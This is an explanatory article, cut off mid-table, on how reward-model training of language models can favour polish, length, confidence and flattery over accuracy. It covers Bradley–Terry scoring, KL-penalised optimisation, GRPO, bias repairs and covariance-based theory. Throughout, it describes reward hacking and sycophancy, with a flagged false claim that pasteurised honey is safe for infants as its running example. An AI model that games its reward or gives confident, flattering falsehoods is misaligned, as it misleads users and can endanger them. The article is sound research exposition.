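# How Training a Language Model on One Reward Can Damage What the Reward Leaves Out

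## How language models are trained on a reward

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, and it produces an answer by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model broad knowledge, but a pretrained model only continues text in the usual way, which is often not what somebody with a question wants. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this later training uses a reward. A program scores each of the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a proxy for what people want from an answer, but it rarely covers everything they want, so a model can improve its score while getting worse at something the score leaves out, such as getting the facts right.

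The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the system being trained is called the "policy". For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, and is usually written π(y | x).

Suppose a parent asks whether honey is safe for an eight-month-old baby's cough. One short answer is that honey isn't safe before the first birthday, because it can carry spores that cause infant botulism, a rare and dangerous illness. Another answer opens with sympathy, lays out a bedtime routine in tidy steps, and recommends a little honey in warm water, adding that using pasteurised honey removes the risk. That last claim is false because the spores survive pasteurisation, and a parent who relied on it could put the child in hospital. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, classifies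 answers like this as "confident errors", a category under the heading of style over substance.

### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

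The comparisons train a reward model. This is another language model, with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. What connects the numbers to the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when answer 1 leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the polished honey answer at 2 and the plain one at 1, and the labeler chose the plain one. The formula gave that choice only a 27% chance, so the training step raises the plain answer's score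 and lowers the other. If the labeler had chosen the polished answer, the training step would have widened its lead.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probabilities, so a high score means that people would probably pick that answer over the alternatives, and it has no fixed relation to truth. The formula also doesn't use the labeler's reasons. A labeler who picked the sympathetic answer for its tone, and never noticed the claim about pasteurisation, contributes the same data point as one who checked every sentence. Fitting then favours whatever features of the text predict the choices, which can include tone and layout.

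The choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team held out one group of labelers and trained reward models on the rest, the models predicted the held-out group's preferences about 70% of the time. That is fairly close to the labelers' own rate of agreement, but it doesn't show that the preferred answers were right, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

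Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the output. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, describes rewards based on whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or whether generated code passes its tests. No such program exists for open-ended advice about a baby's cough, so learned scores are still used for such advice.

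### Raising the score without moving too far

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's answers. The other term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the starting model π_ref, which is usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The weight β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on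 which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to give the plain honey answer as the polished one, and the polished one scores a point higher. At β = 1, the extra point multiplies the polished answer's odds by about 2.7, and the plain answer stays just ahead. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and the polished answer leads by about two and a half to one. At β = 0.1, the factor is roughly 22,000. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but push the policy towards it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it is the same for a move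 towards false medical advice as for an equally large move towards better manners.

The objective still needs an algorithm to pursue it. Ouyang's team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, so that each answer has something to be better or worse than. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's benchmark. The advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and size of the training update, is

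$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, and $\bar{r}$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all G answers in the group. Here are four answers to the honey question, with made-up scores from a reward model that favours polish. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 2.5.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
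| Correct, rambling | 1.5 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| Correct, plain | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Correct, friendly | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Wrong, polished | 8.5 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the whole answer's advantage, so training gives the false sentence about pasteurisation the same weight as the kind opening. The plain, correct answer becomes less probable here because it scored slightly below the average of the answers it was compared with.

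Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the advantages would be the same if all the gaps in the table were a hundred times smaller. Four accurate answers whose rewards differ by a few hundredths of a point because of polish therefore produce updates as large as four answers whose rewards differ widely. The signal disappears only when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out.

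DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve maths problems with tools, leaves it out.

Two other methods will come up often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains on stored pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. SFT makes every example answer more probable, regardless of its quality, and uses no scores or comparisons.

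### What the score covers and what it leaves out

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The true objective is everything the designers want, including qualities the proxy reward does not score. Each of those unscored qualities is an unmeasured objective. For example, if the designers want answers to be accurate but the reward rates only how warm they sound, factual accuracy is an unmeasured objective.

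Designers sometimes know that the reward differs from what they want and accept the difference. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but in their final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The labelers also considered truthfulness during training, so it was measured but given too little weight. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this because putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training required difficult design decisions that they left to later work.

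More often, the true objective can't be observed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes this in its mathematical model, where the proxy comes from a finite number of pairwise comparisons.

Goodhart's law is a general warning about proxies. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart had made the underlying point in 1975 about monetary policy, where a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

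At least three different things can go wrong with a learned score, and people mix them up.

Overfitting, the most familiar of these problems, occurs when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfit after a single pass over the data, when the team had shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on comparisons they kept out of training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses the contrast with overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully match the true objective.

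A policy can also exploit an error in the reward. If the reward model scores certain answers too high on the quality it is supposed to measure, training moves the policy towards those answers. In one of Lambert's examples, a policy repeats rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model's training raises their score. Held-out comparisons may well not reveal this error, since the sampled answers that people compared are unlikely to have contained such repetition.

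Another problem is neglect, in which the reward measures what its designers intended but training damages something the reward doesn't score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. An objective that covers only one aspect of a situation in effect gives the others no weight, so knocking over the vase does not lower the robot's reward. Similarly, if a language model is rewarded only for warmth, the falsehood of a reassurance does not lower the policy's reward, and if false reassurances sound warmer than true warnings, training will produce more of them.

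Papers use different terms for this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) distinguishes "negative side effects", where designers leave out features that turn out to matter, from "reward hacking", where optimisation exploits loopholes in the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, counts both as reward hacking and lists "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions" as one of its mechanisms. The broader usage is reasonable, since in both cases the policy earns reward in a way nobody intended, but it obscures the fact that the two failures need different fixes.

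One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether the failure would still occur if the same reward were measured perfectly. In the honey example, if the developers asked labelers which answer was better overall and the labelers overlooked the line about pasteurisation, the polished answer's high score is a mistake that ratings from a paediatrician would correct. If the developers asked only which answer sounded warmer, the high score is correct, and more ratings for warmth would confirm it. To protect the baby, the developers would have to score accuracy as well, or restrict what the policy may do to sound warmer. Because the answer is identical in both cases, identifying the failure requires knowing what the labelers were asked to judge and what they were able to check.

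Much real data probably falls in between. Lambert describes preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident relative to being accurate. Accuracy still raises a score learned from such data, but a policy can gain more by improving its tone than it loses by getting a fact wrong.

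## How a preference score comes to reward style

A reward model learns its bias towards style from the comparisons it trains on, before any policy trains against it. Raters can see length, tidy structure, a confident tone and agreement with the user at a glance, but they have to look up a claim about botulism to check it. The visible features often predict which answer wins, so the reward model learns to give high scores to answers that have them.

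*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on overconfidence in language models, argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty or say little, and favour fluent, confident ones. That is plausible given how people produce these ratings. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues hired online workers to compare answers so that they could check reward models against people. They told the workers to expect to spend three to four minutes reading a question and two answers, choosing one, and writing a justification. This was a fairly careful setup, since the workers had excellent approval records and had passed a test for AI rating tasks. The team rated one set of answers themselves because the questions, about research on language processing, called for specialist knowledge. A rater without that knowledge can choose between such answers only by how they look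 and sound.

### How layout earns points of its own

Better raters would reduce the problem, but even perfect ones wouldn't prevent it. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to health questions and always choose the more accurate answer. In each pair, one answer is a list and the other is plain prose. Careful answers tend to come as lists, so the list is more accurate in 70 of the pairs. The reward model can recognise the error in the less accurate answer in only half of the pairs.

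| | List more accurate, and chosen | Prose more accurate, and chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can recognise the error | 35 | 15 |
| Reward model can't recognise the error | 35 | 15 |

In the top row, a large penalty for recognisable errors explains every choice. In the bottom row, the reward model detects no difference in accuracy between the two answers, so it can only use layout to distinguish them. The list won 35 times out of 50. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to this 70% win rate gives lists a lead of ln(35/15), or about 0.85 points.

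No rater in this example cared about lists. But the reward model now adds 0.85 points to every list, including one that repeats the false claim about pasteurised honey. If the model doesn't detect that the claim is false, the formula gives the list a 70% chance of beating a correct answer in prose. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise.

Real raters' mistakes make this worse. If raters also overlook the error in five of the bottom-row pairs that prose should have won, and choose the list because it looks more thorough, the count becomes 40 to 10, the lead grows to 1.39 points, and the false answer's chance rises to 80%.

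### Changing one feature at a time

In real preference data, a long answer often also has more lists and more facts, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raises the score. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove that feature. The team compared the two rewrites with each other so that any quirks of rewriting would appear in both.

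They did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user's opinion) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones), with 100 questions for each. The flattery questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Four reward models, all trained on the widely used Skywork collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

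For each feature, the paper reports skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated answer higher, and miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. People sometimes prefer the exaggerated answer, so the ideal skew is the share of pairs in which they do.

The reward models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, and miscalibration was lowest for structure, at roughly 15%. Length is the clearer fault, because the reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people chose it in only 33.7%. The reward models favoured the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people did so in 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and 39.4% of the time across all five features.

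The team also used three general-purpose language models as judges. The models picked the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about 50%.

Some of this disagreement is noise in the human ratings. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people voting at random would average 75%. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. So the human verdict on any single pair of either kind means little, although the overall preference against longer answers is probably real. The alterations can also change content. In the paper's example, a lengthened answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol, so a reward model could be responding to the extra content.

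To find where the biases came from, the team examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the same arithmetic as in the health example, those win rates correspond to leads of about 0.64 and 0.18 points. A reward model could learn a shortcut from this imbalance, though the imbalance doesn't prove that this happened.

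The reward model also favoured exaggerated features that people, on the whole, slightly disliked. Over the altered pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

### Why the exceptions don't help much

Preference data also contain many cases in which people chose the shorter or plainer answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models tend to memorize such cases one by one. These cases may therefore do less to correct a rule like "longer is better" than their number suggests.

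The researchers trained a separate copy of the reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from five. For each comparison, they took the average probability that the copies trained on it gave to the response the human chose, and subtracted the average for the copies not trained on it. Suppose these averages are 0.95 and 0.40. The difference of 0.55 means that the model memorised the comparison rather than learning a general rule that covers it.

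The reward models favoured longer, more complex answers by default, so they needed little memorising to fit comparisons in which people had chosen those answers. They also favoured answers that complied with the request, and had to memorise the cases in which people had preferred a simpler answer or a refusal. A reward model can therefore fit the exceptions in its training data and still favour length and compliance on new questions.

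In a dataset of answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the reward models' behaviour was which language model had written the answer. People preferred some of these language models to others, and the reward models learned to recognise the favourites by their style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this in five publicly available reward models, whose scores rose or fell with how typical an answer was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Shortcuts like these also inflate test results when the test comparisons come from the same dataset as the training comparisons.

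Verhoeven and colleagues did not find that flattery mattered much overall, which is some evidence that its role depends on the dataset. Their reward models were small, at about a billion parameters, but a scaled-down rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are associations, as the researchers acknowledge, and don't establish which features the reward models use internally.

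### Plain and right against polished and wrong

The altered pairs show the effect of changing style while keeping the substance roughly the same. Testing whether style can outweigh a factual error would instead require comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) contains such pairs in chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each question has a good answer and a subtly flawed one. Both come in a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting, which makes nine pairings per question. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the Easy score covers pairings in which the good answer has the more elaborate style, the Normal score those in which the styles match, and the Hard score those in which the good answer is plainer. The Hard score is the closest to the honey example. A reward model that relies on length or formatting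 does well on Easy and badly on Hard, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, while one that relies on content does well on both.

Nearly 40 reward models were tested on the benchmark, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the worse answer. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, lists the scores of an earlier NVIDIA reward model with 70 billion parameters. That model chose the good answer 92.5% of the time on Easy but 43.1% on Hard, where guessing would average 50%, even though the answers had the same substance in both cases.

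Fein and colleagues varied style more narrowly. To test length, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of grade-school maths problems, both somewhat under 200 words on average, and had a language model pad the correct one to about 480 words. An older reward model couldn't tell the correct solution from the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct one once that was padded, so it was evidently rewarding the padding. Several newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was padded, which means that some padded correct solutions scored below shorter incorrect ones. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

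Confidence had a more uniform effect. When the team put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and left the wrong answers as flat statements, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it.

To test for flattery, the researchers kept only questions for which the reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no view. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user, and the reward models favoured that wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Selecting the questions this way rules out ignorance as an explanation for the result.

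### Repairing the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed a fix that changes the training data. For a feature such as jargon, they took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had much of it, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model further on between 500 and 1,000 of these new comparisons per feature, so that it would learn to associate the feature with rejected answers.

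Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness and jargon, by about 23 and 17 points. It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, but the confidence intervals for these three changes include zero.

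The team attributes the rises to overcorrection, which the method does make more likely. None of the new comparisons has a good answer with jargon beating a bad one without it, so the reward model learns to prefer answers without jargon. Reversing a preference for a surface feature this way helps when the reward model favored the feature too strongly, but does harm when the model already matched people, as it did with structure.

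Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the training objective instead. Their method, PRISM, handles several shortcuts at once. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R$$

where σ is the function that turns a lead in points into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. K measures how similar the two answers are in their shortcut features, from zero to one. When they are similar, style can't explain the choice, and the reward model has to find a slightly larger lead in something else. The weight λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so this demand is at most a tenth of a point. R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature over a batch of answers, which directly penalises a score that rises with length.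 A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as flattery. The list of features oddly includes a rating of helpfulness, which most developers would want the reward to follow.

PRISM's scores for the RM-Bench answers had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while the scores of a standard reward model built on the same language model correlated strongly with length. Yet PRISM got only 46.9% on the Hard part of RM-Bench, almost the same as a Skywork reward model of the same size trained on different data.

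There are two likely reasons. First, Ye and colleagues don't list headings or bullet points among the features they extracted, and those are exactly what RM-Bench varies. Second, the correlations pool answers to many questions, and Fein and colleagues warn that a correction aimed at a pooled statistic may not work for choosing between answers to the same question.

Their own repair works inside a trained reward model, which represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. They average these numbers over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents hedging, and they remove the part of each answer's numbers that lies along it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in every model, and reduced the length biases too. It lowered performance on a general test by less than a percentage point.

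Correcting the reward models did not work for flattery. Any correction that lowered the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong also lowered it for agreeing with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Users are often right, so agreement is evidence of accuracy, and the reward models don't represent that evidence separately from the bias.

The largest gain on the hard pairings came from using the raters' reasons, which ordinary comparisons discard. Wang and colleagues started from a dataset in which people had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. A language model turned the feedback into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and the team kept those on which the raters agreed. Their reward model reads a question, an answer and a principle, and predicts yes or no. The table compares it with a standard Bradley–Terry model trained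 on the same questions and answers, and with the models discussed above.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NVIDIA model, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 76.4% | 43.1% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, same questions and answers | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained on named principles | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% |

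The researchers help the last model by giving it a suitable principle for each category of question during the test, but this accounts for little of the gain. When they used accuracy of information as the principle for every question, the model still scored 79.6% on Hard. A version trained on a single yes-or-no label for helpfulness scored 72.2%, so having many separate reasons in the training data seems to matter.

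In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea with a judge that writes out its reasoning. The judge lists the differences between two answers, labels each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (such as length), and turns the material ones into criteria before giving a verdict. It is rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the reward is larger the better its listed differences match a reference list. Their eight-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench. They describe their results as state of the art, but a larger model from Wang and colleagues had already reached 86.2%.

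### Removing a bias doesn't supply the facts

A perfect repair for style would stop style from affecting the reward model's scores. In the table of 100 health comparisons, it would cut the list's lead from 0.85 points to zero. The false answer's chance of winning would fall only from 70% to 50%, because the reward model still couldn't detect the error.

The Normal scores on RM-Bench roughly indicate how much would remain, since the two answers in each pair have the same style. The model trained on named principles still chose the flawed answer in about 15% of those pairs, and PRISM did so in about 24%. Fein and colleagues tested this more directly by using reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, before and after removing the length bias. The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. There was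 little length bias to remove in that test, but more than a third of the chosen solutions were still wrong without it.

A reward model can penalise a false flourish when it has learned the relevant fact. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the example of a reward model scoring answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, and adding that the city is also known as the City of Love lowered the score. This is a single example, and the fact is much easier than what honey can carry or whether pasteurisation destroys it.

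The repairs also mostly keep the original raters' verdicts. The added-jargon comparisons still treat the answer people chose as better, and Chen and colleagues discard any worked example whose verdict differs from the human label. If the raters missed an error, the repaired reward model learns from the same mistake, unless somebody relabels the comparisons for factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues check the quotations in their worked examples only to confirm that they appear in the answers. A worked example could quote the line about pasteurised honey, label it a material difference, count it in the answer's favour, and still pass the check, because the line is in the answer.

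## Why qualities outside the reward get worse

If the reward leaves out a quality such as accuracy, it creates no incentive to protect or damage that quality. Accuracy falls only if raising the score conflicts with giving true answers. Theorists have usually modelled this conflict as competition for a limited resource. This approach gives clear results, but it fits language models only loosely, because one answer can be both polished and true.

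### Qualities that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world and gives an AI system a proxy reward that covers only some of them. The state of the world is a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the designer's utility U(s) increases with each attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system increases the proxy reward step by step for as long as it can.

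The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process hasn't settled.

This argument holds no matter how much the designer values the missing attribute. Even if the designer cares a thousand times more about accuracy than about warmth, optimizing a proxy that covers only warmth drives accuracy to its minimum. That minimum might be tolerable, however, so the theorem doesn't establish that the designer ends up worse off.

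The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising a proxy pushes the designer's utility below any chosen level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) This rules out worlds where ever larger gains in one attribute keep making up for losses in another. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum for the chosen level of utility. The result holds for every proxy that leaves something out, and for every method of optimising it.

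Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. If each extra unit of warmth adds less value for the resources it uses, and that value shrinks towards zero, then eventually more warmth adds almost nothing but still takes resources from accuracy.

The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. With made-up starting values, the process looks like this:

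| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement compared with the other two qualities. Midway, all four are equally scarce. After that, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it began. A designer who checked at the midpoint would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

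Unlimited loss requires a resource that keeps becoming available as the attribute missing from the reward falls. Here the limit is on the sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the resource again. The system therefore stops at zero, and the loss stays modest. This means the example isn't quite a case of the second theorem, although the paper presents it as one.

The paper also proves, more generally, that a small amount of optimisation raises utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and if the system never wastes the resources it frees up. Different attributes meet the first condition as optimisation proceeds, so a designer following this rule would have to keep revising the proxy.

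### Polish doesn't have to cost accuracy

The items on a recommendation page plausibly compete for its limited space, but it is less obvious what warmth and truth would compete for in an answer about honey. The polished answer could keep its sympathy and tidy steps, leave out the honey, and explain that honey isn't safe before a baby's first birthday, while staying about as long and just as kind.

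Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the damage is unavoidable. They use Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of why workers neglect tasks their employers can't measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and each quality improves with effort at a decreasing rate. The system acts partly on the reward and partly on the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some degree. Wang and Huang prove that the system spends either too little effort or, at best, the ideal amount on each quality outside the reward.

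Suppose warmth and accuracy each equal the square root of the effort spent on them, the designer values them equally, and the reward covers only warmth. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. If the reward and the designer's goals each count for half, warmth gets a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. Effort is best divided in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 80% goes to warmth and 20% to accuracy.

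Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their assumptions. Every answer does use a finite amount of computation, but they also assume that effort on one quality does nothing for the others, which may not always hold. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) sets out the economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes another harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. Accuracy and good presentation can be complements. Writing out a dosage calculation line by line makes it easier to read and may also make a mistake less likely.

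The theorem also shows only that the system falls short of an ideal, not that it is worse than it was before training. If the model in the example had spent 10% of its effort on accuracy before training, the move to 20% would be an improvement, even though it is still below the ideal of 50%.

Whether style conflicts with accuracy depends on the particular qualities and questions, so a trade-off has to be demonstrated for each case. Under a tight word limit, a warning about botulism leaves less room for reassurance. An accurate answer to an open scientific question has to admit uncertainty, which conflicts with a reward for sounding sure. Warmth conflicts with accuracy when the truth is unwelcome, but not when it is good news.

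Every policy's probabilities add up to one, so if some answers become more probable, others must become less so. The tradeoff is therefore between whole answers rather than between qualities. Accuracy falls when the answers that gain probability are less accurate than the ones that lose it, whether or not an answer could be both polished and true.

### A rule for when an unmeasured quality falls

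This can be made exact for the KL-penalised objective in the first section. In symbols, its best policy for a given prompt is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well. The objective of any other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from this one, and that divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same.

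The quantity 1/β measures how hard the reward pushes. At zero, the policy is the starting model. As 1/β grows, the probability of each answer changes at a rate equal to its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{d(1/\beta)} = \pi(y)\left( r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r] \right)$$

Now let u(y) be some quality that the reward leaves out. It could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying both sides by u(y) and adding up over all answers gives

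$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[u\,r] - \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{Cov}(u, r)$$

A quality outside the reward, measured by u, improves while the covariance is positive, meaning that among the answers the policy currently gives, those with higher u tend to have higher rewards. The quality gets worse once the covariance is negative and answers with higher u tend to have lower rewards.

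If u is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward's variance, which is never negative. The proxy reward therefore keeps rising until all the answers the policy still gives have the same score. Other qualities are not guaranteed to rise, because their covariance with the reward can be negative.

When u is simply correct or incorrect, and p is the share of correct answers, the covariance equals

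$$p(1-p)\left( \bar{r}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wrong}} \right)$$

where the bars denote average rewards. The direction then depends only on which group scores higher on average. The speed also depends on how mixed the answers are. If a policy gets a question right 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, against 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time, so the same gap in reward moves it far more slowly. A bias in the reward therefore does most of its damage on questions where the model is unsure.

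*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives closely related results for one unwanted behaviour, agreeing with a user's false belief. It also shows that the total change in the behaviour from the starting model to any chosen β is the covariance of the behaviour with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model, divided by Z. As β shrinks, the exponential gives increasingly more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with very high rewards can therefore reverse the direction of the change, even when the group they belong to scores lower on average.

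The covariance in this rule is computed across answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives high scores on easy questions, which the policy usually gets right, and low scores on hard ones. Reward and accuracy would be correlated across the dataset, but that correlation wouldn't improve accuracy, because training can only change how the policy answers each question.

### An example with four answers

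Suppose the starting model gives four kinds of answer to the honey question and the reward scores only style. The table shows the formula's results at increasing pressure. Percentages are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.

| Answer | Reward | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 0 | 20% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
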